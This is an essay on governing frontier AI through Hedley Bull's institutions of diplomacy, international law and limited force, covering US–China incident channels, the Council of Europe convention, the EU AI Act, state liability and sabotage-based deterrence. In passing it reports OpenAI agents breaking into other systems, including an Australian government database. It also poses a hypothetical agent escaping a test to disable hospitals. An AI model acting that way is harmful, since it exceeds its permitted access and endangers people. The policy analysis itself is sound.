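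Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Slowing down is real restraint, though temporary. But a company can slow down because one of its own systems has alarmed its staff, without any involvement from diplomats.

### Gathering information

Governments learn about other countries from many people, including journalists and spies. Bull thought resident diplomats had one kind of information that was hard to get elsewhere, because it came from dealing daily with a country's leading politicians. The essay published by E-International Relations gives an example from the peace talks between Egypt and Israel in 1977–79, when President Carter's administration relied heavily on the American ambassador in Cairo to judge the mood of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat.

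This kind of information matters for AI because each government's actions depend on how much it thinks the other fears the technology, as in the earlier model of two equal states. If Washington and Beijing were both more afraid than they admitted, a good ambassador might find out.

Trump's statements about AI have made his position hard for Chinese diplomats to read. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, recounts that Trump called fears about AI a hoax in September. Hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. Yet in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their talks, he told Xi that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. By the next morning the White House had not published its own account. Trump may have been candid in private, or just polite,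 or the ministry may have made him sound more cooperative than he was. An official in Beijing would have to decide which statements to believe before recommending any limit on Chinese laboratories.

Governments have done better at gathering technical information, mostly by setting up bodies outside the diplomatic service. At Bletchley they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed a network, which has since run joint tests. Its members learn a good deal about how to examine a model, but because China does not belong, they learn very little about what Chinese developers are building.

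Scientists have sometimes gone further than officials. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, among other red lines. The researchers could not commit their governments, but officials on both sides now know that the other side's leading experts share some of their fears.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be the first official arrangement of this kind between the United States and China. It would not reveal either side's test results, and each might withhold its best tests for cyberattacks because they would show what it can detect. But if both governments used the same test, each would at least know what the other meant when it called a model safe.

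### Reducing friction

Bull thought that friction was always present between political communities with different values and prejudices. Neumann complained that Bull asserted that diplomacy helps reduce this friction but did not analyse how. The two countries' record on AI helps to show what reducing it can involve.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi had wanted the controls loosened, and it would not have been surprising if the meeting had been cancelled. In July 2024 Beijing had suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over US weapons sales to Taiwan. But the summit went ahead, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and Xi still called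 for coordination on AI safety.

Bessent also kept the military understanding separate from commercial rivalry. In the same interview he called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, but he insisted that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". If two rivals can quarrel about chips without breaking off talks on accidents, they have reduced friction in the way Bull had in mind.

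Neither government conceded anything in the dispute itself, though. Washington kept its export controls, and Beijing kept trying to replace American chips. By making war less likely, this kind of diplomacy may make both governments more comfortable with racing. That is still worthwhile if war is the greater danger, but people who mainly fear losing control of AI have less reason to welcome it.

### Symbolising a society of states

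The AI summits have provided visible evidence of an international society, as Bull thought embassies did. At Bletchley, a Chinese vice minister appeared on stage with ministers from the United States and Europe while Washington was restricting chip sales to Beijing. Some British politicians, including former prime minister Liz Truss, had wanted China kept out. China's presence showed that the British government saw the danger as one shared by rivals.

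The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 sent the same signal more strongly. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the Beijing summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The specialists DigiChina consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain about the promise of the new channels.

Bull also wrote of a "diplomatic culture", which he defined (as quoted by Kerr) as the "common stock of ideas and values" held by states' official representatives. On AI, this stock is largely the phrase "human control". Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons in 2024. Speakers at the Security Council used something close to it for AI in general in September 2026, and Xi repeated it in Washington the next day and again at Shenzhen. The shared phrase is useful because a government that has used it often will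 find it awkward to defend a system that nobody can switch off. But governments can all repeat it without agreeing on what control requires.

### Does diplomacy make international society or reflect it?

Neumann also thought Bull had given diplomacy and the other institutions "an epiphenomenal hue" by treating them as reflections of international society, so that they looked like by-products of a society that would exist anyway.

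The E-International Relations essay defends Bull by going through his five functions of diplomacy. States cannot form a society without exchanging messages, and they have to negotiate their shared rules. The diplomats who made the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, for example, helped establish the idea of sovereignty that later diplomats took for granted. The essay concludes that diplomacy and shared rules influence each other, since Bull also thought diplomacy was possible only because states already accepted some complicated rules. Kerr cites a later book by Neumann and two colleagues that goes further, arguing that diplomacy is less one of five institutions than the place where the other four operate.

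One test of AI diplomacy is whether any meeting led someone to do something they would not otherwise have done. Meetings mostly did not change what the two leading powers did. The American position changed with the presidency, and three summits had no visible effect on it. Washington proposed a channel for incidents after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In these cases diplomacy followed interests that had formed elsewhere, which is close to how Neumann said Bull saw it.

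Diplomacy did produce some smaller results. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes at a summit, and other countries copied them. Companies that had never published a safety framework wrote one because they had promised ministers to do so. Nobody's interests required the deadline of February 2025, which existed only because diplomats had scheduled another meeting. Diplomacy created new habits among companies and allied governments, and Bull thought of an institution as a set of habits and practices.

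AI diplomacy has not yet produced any agreements between Washington and Beijing that affect what developers build. It still could, since the states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 took eleven years to agree on inspections, but frontier AI may develop too quickly for diplomats to take that long.

| Function | Best evidence that diplomacy performed it | What was missing | Effect on frontier development |
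|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | The American–Chinese agreement on a channel for incidents | A definition of an incident, and public evidence that the channel works | None |
| Negotiating agreements | The Seoul commitments, including the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous | Anyone to judge or punish a breach | Some: about a dozen companies published frameworks, though several later loosened them |
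| Gathering information | A shared scientific report and joint tests by allied institutes | Access to a rival's laboratories | Slight: developers learn of some flaws before release |
| Reducing friction | Talks on AI that survived new chip controls | Any settlement of the dispute over chips | None, and possibly a race that both sides find easier to live with |
| Symbolising the society of states | American and Chinese signatures at Bletchley and New Delhi | An obligation specific enough for a state to break | None directly |

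## Does international law reach those who build frontier AI?

The United States and China have not agreed on anything that changes what AI developers build. Other governments would have less need to wait for them if international law already obliged states to control their AI laboratories. Bull's account of international law helps to explain why such a duty might exist, and why it would fall on governments before it fell on companies.

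### What Bull thought international law was for

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull gave international law three functions, one of which is to identify a society of sovereign states as the supreme principle for organising mankind politically. People could have chosen a universal empire or a single community of individuals instead. Choosing states also gave them most of the rights and duties under international law. OpenAI is not a party to the UN Charter and cannot break it, so international law reaches an AI laboratory mostly by requiring some government to act.

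International law also sets out the basic rules of coexistence, which limit violence, require states to keep their agreements, and protect each state's authority over its own territory.

The third function Bull gives international law is to help mobilise compliance with the rules. He was referring to what governments do when they put a bargain into legal form, not to policing. They tell each other what they intend, define where the obligation starts and stops, and create an expectation that it will last. Leaders who repeat the phrase "human control" at summits have done very little of this.

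Bull thought states could obey the law without a sovereign to enforce it. Some obey from habit or because they value the rule, and some because a stronger state might punish them. Often they obey because they want other states to do the same. A government leaves foreign ambassadors alone, for example, because it has its own ambassadors abroad. Bull also denied that violations prove the law has no force, since a government that breaks a rule usually offers an excuse and so concedes that it owes one.

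Reciprocity could help between two countries that both have frontier laboratories, since each wants the other's agents kept out of its hospitals. It helps Australia much less. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, but Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so it can't threaten to be equally careless in return. A country in that position needs something else the other side wants, such as customers.

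The table lists the main law, and possible future law, that bears on a developer training a frontier model.

| Source | Whom it binds | What the developer must do during training | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No one until it enters into force, then its parties | Nothing directly | National bodies, with reports to a conference |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | No one | Nothing | No one |
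| Autonomous weapons talks | No one yet | Nothing | Undecided |
| Duty to prevent serious harm abroad | Every state, though its scope is disputed | Whatever its government requires | A court, if both states accept one |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply models in the EU | Document, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents | The European Commission |

### The Council of Europe convention

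The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). This framework convention requires parties to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. To take effect, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state and no EU country has signed separately, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from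 non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. China took no part in the drafting, so it can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

Even then, the convention would bind private companies only loosely. Parties must apply it in full to public authorities and anyone acting for them. For other private actors, each party may apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU says it will rely on its AI Act. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear scope is especially serious because private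 companies do so much of the development of AI.

The exemptions narrow the convention's reach further. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris notes that the security exemption applies regardless of what kind of body does the work, so a private laboratory working for an intelligence agency could benefit from it.

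Another exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which would include most of what happens inside a frontier laboratory. But the exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could reasonably interpret this limit to cover tests of capable agents on computers that can reach the internet, because an escaped agent might read people's medical records. Parties must also, as appropriate, share information about risks that arise in research.

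Each party would appoint its own independent body to oversee compliance, and would report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference could make recommendations, but there would be no international court or inspectorate to enforce them. Every party would have to accept an amendment, so unlike the members of the ozone treaty, these states could not quickly tighten an outdated limit.

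### What UN resolutions add

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States proposed, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. No state voted against either. The American text, which Natorski quotes, refers to risks from the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems, including those that begin in the laboratory. But such resolutions are recommendations, and a developer would break no law by ignoring one.

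They do have the advantage that every UN member takes part. Chesterman cites a UN advisory body, which found that the G7 countries belonged to all of the other prominent AI governance efforts it examined and that more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

Recommendations can also turn into law. In 1963 the General Assembly declared principles for outer space, and four years later states put most of them into the Outer Space Treaty. Verity Harding sees AI as a similar "blank sheet for global norms", though Chesterman, reviewing her book, thinks she exaggerates. Unlike AI law, the space treaty makes each state internationally responsible for what its private companies do, and obliges it to authorise and continually supervise them. Governments agreed to this when almost nobody else could reach orbit, and they would find it harder to accept for AI, where private companies came first.

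### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose separate protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers.

The last stage of these talks shows how consensus can weaken a proposal. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states then asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) describes a later compromise that moved the deadline to 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a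 UN resolution on these weapons.

All 128 parties to the convention had to agree, however, and on 21 November they failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia among the opponents. Washington preferred voluntary norms, and Moscow argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The parties gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

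The 98 states that campaigners count as supporting or open to a binding instrument could negotiate one elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention disappointed them. Most countries eventually joined their ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise such weapons, but it would govern what armies may deploy, so a company could still train the general-purpose model that an army later adapted to choose targets.

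### When a laboratory in one state harms another

The duty to prevent serious harm abroad is much older than any of these texts, and it already binds states. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for a private smelter in British Columbia whose fumes had damaged land in Washington state. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

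Suppose a company in state A trains an AI agent that escapes during a test and disables a hospital network in state B. Patients die, and B wants A to pay compensation.

B first has to connect the harm to A's government. International law treats the acts of a state's officials as the state's own, and does the same for private people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Funding and encouragement are not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan rebels did, even though it had armed, trained and financed them. A claim that A itself attacked the hospitals will fail unless A's government was directing the company's work.

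B has a better case if it argues instead that A failed in its own duty of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against a danger it knew or should have known about. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission proposed that states should authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks and notify countries that could be harmed. The proposal covered activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many researchers see frontier AI that way. A would also struggle to claim that it didn't know of the danger, because the UN scientific panel warned about such agents in September 2026.

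A could argue that the duty does not extend to computer networks, because the commission was writing about harm through physical consequences, such as smoke or radiation. States disagree about this. France and the Netherlands treat the duty as binding there, but Britain and Israel have doubted that it is law yet. A could also argue that it took reasonable steps. If it required the safety tests that were standard at the time and the company passed them, B would have to explain what more A should have done, when nobody has a reliable method for making such systems safe. This defence becomes easier the less scientists know about controlling AI, unless judges decide that a state in this position should not have permitted the test at all.

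B would also have difficulty proving its case, because the company's logs are in A and the agent may have passed through servers in several other countries. International judges can draw inferences when the other side has exclusive control of the evidence, but they do not presume that a state knew about everything on its territory. B would have to show that A knew or should have known of the risk, and that proper supervision would probably have prevented the deaths.

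Even if B can show all this, it needs a court that can hear the claim. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, during the case Nicaragua brought against it, and China has not given its own. Most frontier laboratories are in these two countries, and if A is either of them, the claim will most likely go no further. B could still suspend some of its own obligations towards A as a proportionate countermeasure, or the families could sue the company in A's courts. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe, no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

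A small improvement might still matter. In the earlier example of ten states, a state that raced gained 4 and lost 2 itself, while the other nine lost 18 between them. If it had to compensate them in full, it would not race. Suppose instead that they have an even chance at each of four steps: showing that the duty applies, that the state broke it, that the breach caused the harm, and that a court can hear the case. They would then recover their losses one time in sixteen. The racing state would expect to owe about 1.1 in compensation, leaving it 0.9 ahead. If the states had accepted a court's jurisdiction in advance, only the first three steps would remain. The expected compensation would rise to 2.25, more than the state's net gain of 2, so it would lose by racing.

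The odds are invented, and no compensation scheme would work for a catastrophe whose damage a state could not afford to cover, but space law shows that governments can remove some of these steps. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars, about half what Canada had asked for. A similar rule for AI would spare B from having to prove that A was careless. It would also give A a strong reason to supervise its laboratories before anything went wrong.

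### Reaching developers through the European market

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is domestic law, so it can place duties on companies directly. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. A company that changes its product for 450 million Europeans often finds it simpler to sell the same version everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect".

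Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that released models earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must also test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

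The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion.

The best-known delay concerns the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

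Of the laws discussed here, the EU's AI Act applies most directly to training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, which may be before training is complete. Many companies also signed a code of practice in 2025 that explains how to meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted all of it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

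The Act sets no ceiling on what a company may build, though, and whether it applies depends on whether the company wants to sell. It generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and it also excludes systems used only for defence or national security. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers could largely avoid the Act, and so could a government that trained one in secret.

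Companies can also withhold products. In 2024 Meta did not license its new image-reading models to users based in the EU. The United States has leverage too. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Europe's market gives it more influence over American laboratories than any treaty does, but Europe can lose that influence by demanding more than access to its market is worth. Europe has less influence over Chinese developers that release model weights for free and have few European sales to protect.

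### Whether law is too slow to matter

Chesterman recalls that in 1980 David Collingridge described an early version of the "evidence dilemma", in which a technology has become difficult and expensive to control by the time its harm is plain. Chesterman adds that states outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

The Council of Europe convention, for example, had waited 25 months for ratifications by October 2026. At the pace the UN panel reported, the tasks AI can do became at least 12 times as complex in that time. A treaty that named a model size or method in 2024 would have been out of date before it took effect.

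Defenders of law can reply that Bull never expected law to restrain states by itself, and that it sets expectations the other institutions use. The officials staffing the American–Chinese alert channel need a definition of an incident, and lawyers are good at writing definitions. If two great powers wanted other countries to respect a limit on training, they would need a text to show them. A weaker state that imposed sanctions over an unsafe laboratory would find more support if it could name the duty the laboratory's government had broken.

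This reply is persuasive where governments already want roughly the same thing. It does not help much with a limit on training, because the leading states have no shared expectation for the law to record.

States can make international law quickly when their common interest is clear. Five months after Chernobyl, the same governments that brought no claim for compensation adopted a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. The drafters worked fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the subject the year before. Governments could prepare for an AI accident in the same way by agreeing now on a model text that specifies which incidents a state must report, to whom and within how many hours.

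## Could limited force restrain AI without a general war?

If a government breaks its promises about AI, other states could attack its data centres, even though it may never face a court. Bull counted war among the institutions of international society because states have sometimes used force to keep order. But the two countries that lead in AI both have nuclear weapons, so any force between them would have to stop far short of a general war.

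### What Bull thought war was for

In *War and International Order*, a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) had no doubt that war had been an institution of international society and remained one. He thought war could uphold the law and preserve the balance of power, and that it might also bring about just change, for which states had sometimes fought. Williams notes in *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities* that Bull added this third use "more doubtfully". As an example, Bull observed that other states had acquiesced when India annexed the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961.

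States limited the use of force so that it could serve these purposes. They reserved it for sovereign governments, expected those governments to name an acceptable cause, restricted how armies fight and let neutral countries stay out. Bull doubted that the formal laws of war had much effect by themselves, because armies tend to follow such laws when it suits them. But he recognised "tacit rules of the game", which governments improvise because they are afraid of war.

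Nuclear weapons affected each use of war differently. States can still use force to uphold international law against a country without nuclear weapons. In 1991 a coalition acting under a UN resolution drove Iraq out of Kuwait. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the governments that condemned it sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but none sent an army to fight Russia, a nuclear power.

Great powers used to fight one another to preserve the balance of power, as they did against Napoleon. Saass22 Wiki records Bull's view that the threat of war, more than war itself, now determines relations among the great nuclear powers. According to Williams, Bull thought a general nuclear war would show that international society had collapsed. Nuclear weapons did less to prevent wars for just change than other kinds of war, provided that no nuclear power cared enough to intervene. Portugal's NATO allies,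 for example, did not fight for Goa.

A war between the United States and China to stop an AI programme could destroy the international society it was meant to protect. A threat to damage the programme might stop it without a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most widely discussed proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless, and that its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by covertly disrupting its training, attacking its computers or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. A government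 that expected sabotage would not try to dominate the others.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It would restrain how developers build AI as well as how they release or use it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that rivals in a race each try to speed up and slow the other down, whereas mutual deterrence would slow both.

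Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's project before the rival could use it, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, thinks this difference is a serious flaw. He points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not become a direct war between the superpowers because neither side could win by striking first. Under MAIM, striking first would be the normal way to keep the peace.

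### Red lines and false alarms

*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. A state has to know what it must not do and believe that others will punish it for doing so. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a state lets AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. This may be hard to recognise in practice, because AI already does much of the work at leading laboratories and people could hand over the rest gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack.

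David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that a vague red line can still work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. But a laboratory that stopped supervising the AIs doing its research would look much the same from outside, whereas everyone would notice if the American power grid went dark.

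AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to watch one another's progress than the proposal assumes. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project. Intelligence agencies would notice such a project 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. If they raise an alarm, the chance that the project exists is:

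(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two in three attacks would then hit a country that had not crossed the line. If inspections cut false alarms to 1%, about 83% of attacks would hit a country that had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting them. A government might also respond by hiding its work.

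### Would the threat deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja say frontier AI is vulnerable for now. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Mazarr replies that AI work in either country involves hundreds of targets, and that neither could hit so many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both may be right, since a state could probably damage a particular training run but could not stop a whole country from developing AI.

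Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem, which is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its programme whether it stops or is sabotaged. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to a government, rivals would sabotage its project 90% of the time, and sabotage would leave it as well off as if it had stopped. Trying is then worth 1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the government tries.

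Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat burdens a government even if nobody carries it out. In the example, if protecting its project used up the equivalent of 2, trying would be worth −1 and the government would stop. They also think repeated, mounting sabotage could slow a determined rival and push it towards less risky methods. This makes the proposal more plausible as a way to delay AI development, but a government that believed its survival depended on winning would value dominance at far more than 10, so it might still try.

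Protecting AI projects also makes the next stage of escalation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore asks states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, and say that their strategy is not meant to slow progress. These proposals might prevent a war, but they would not restrict what developers build.

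MAIM also depends on each side knowing how far the other will go. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watched the other's laboratories with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would make governments this fearful whether or not anyone adopted their proposal, and that an agreed ladder of responses would reduce the fear. They have a point, since governments can already sabotage one another's laboratories. But a public doctrine would make them more likely to treat any unexplained failure as an attack.

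Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubted that a state could always tell who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, less convincingly, that this does not matter because a project can be at risk even if nobody knows who would attack it. But they also describe early, limited sabotage as a message that the other side has crossed a line. A government cannot act on such a message if it does not know who sent it or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault.

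### Three attacks on weapons programmes

States have tried to stop weapons programmes by force before, without starting a general war.

| Attack | Aim | Estimated delay | Legal response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Keep Iraq from making plutonium for a bomb | Disputed, because Iraq turned to a secret programme | The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel but imposed no sanctions | Little at the time, as Iraq was already fighting Iran |
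| Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010 | Damage Iran's uranium centrifuges | Almost nothing to about two years | None from the Security Council | Cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, which American officials blamed on Iran |
| Israel and the United States strike Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium | A few months to two years | The Security Council met but adopted no resolution | Twelve days of war, including Iranian missiles fired at an American base in Qatar |

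The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's air attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor did more harm than good, although it destroyed the reactor in minutes and is usually cited as a success. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors were watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a hidden effort to enrich uranium. An AI laboratory that expected an attack might likewise move its work to a hidden site from one that outsiders could see.

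Stuxnet is closer to what *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes. It destroyed about a thousand of the roughly nine thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran did not go to war over it. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither has admitted responsibility. The attackers therefore could not openly use the attack to tell Iran what to stop doing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries. Iran replaced its centrifuges and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

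The 2025 strikes did much more physical damage but left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors had been tracking about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade. After the strikes they could no longer account for all of it, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja presented Iran as an example of how states might hold back a dangerous programme by force. But five months later the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

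None of the targets in these cases had nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not have to fear the kind of response China or the United States could make. The value of a delay is also different for AI. A delay of one or two years was useful against nuclear programmes that needed many more years to build a bomb. Leading American and Chinese models are only months apart, so a shorter delay could erase a lead and restore the balance of power. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the risk would return when the laboratory resumed work, perhaps in more of a hurry.

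### Data centres in the Gulf war

Iran retaliated for the killing of Khamenei by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

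Amazon divides its cloud in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. Tom's Hardware reports that Iranian drone strikes took two of them offline. Amazon reported structural damage and lost power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* says that some services were still disrupted ten days later.

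The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are hard to protect. Large buildings that depend on a steady power supply are easy targets even for fairly cheap drones. But these buildings ran ordinary cloud services, and there is no sign that the damage delayed a frontier model. Iran was also retaliating for an attack, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether a country at peace would bomb a rival's data centre because of a training run.

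It is unclear how much the attack had to do with AI. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the site did work for the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* adds that American forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them. The strikes certainly made it harder for people in two smaller countries to pay for things. Attacking a data centre to stop an AI project would probably cause similar harm, because armies, laboratories and banks can all rent space in the same buildings.

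### Limited war or preventive attack

Bull accepted war as a way to preserve the balance of power, so his theory gives some support to a state that uses force against a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly regard an attempt to dominate everyone through superintelligence as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack, though some lawyers would include an imminent attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed another country's laboratory because of what that country's government might do with a future system would be waging preventive war.

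Even Vattel, from whom Bull took his definition of the balance, thought a neighbour's growing power justified an attack only if there was also some sign of injustice or ambition. A Chinese lawyer could cite the "race to achieve global dominance" in the American AI Action Plan as such a sign, and an American lawyer would no doubt find something from Beijing to quote in reply. Without an agreed test, each government would decide for itself whether the other's conduct justified force.

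Limited damage does not make an attack a limited war in Bull's sense. Stuxnet killed nobody, but Iran had never accepted that other states could sabotage its centrifuges under certain conditions. Nor would a state whose AI laboratory was attacked today have accepted such attacks, however precise they were. The attack would be preventive, and if it did not lead to a wider war, it would be because the victim chose to hold back.

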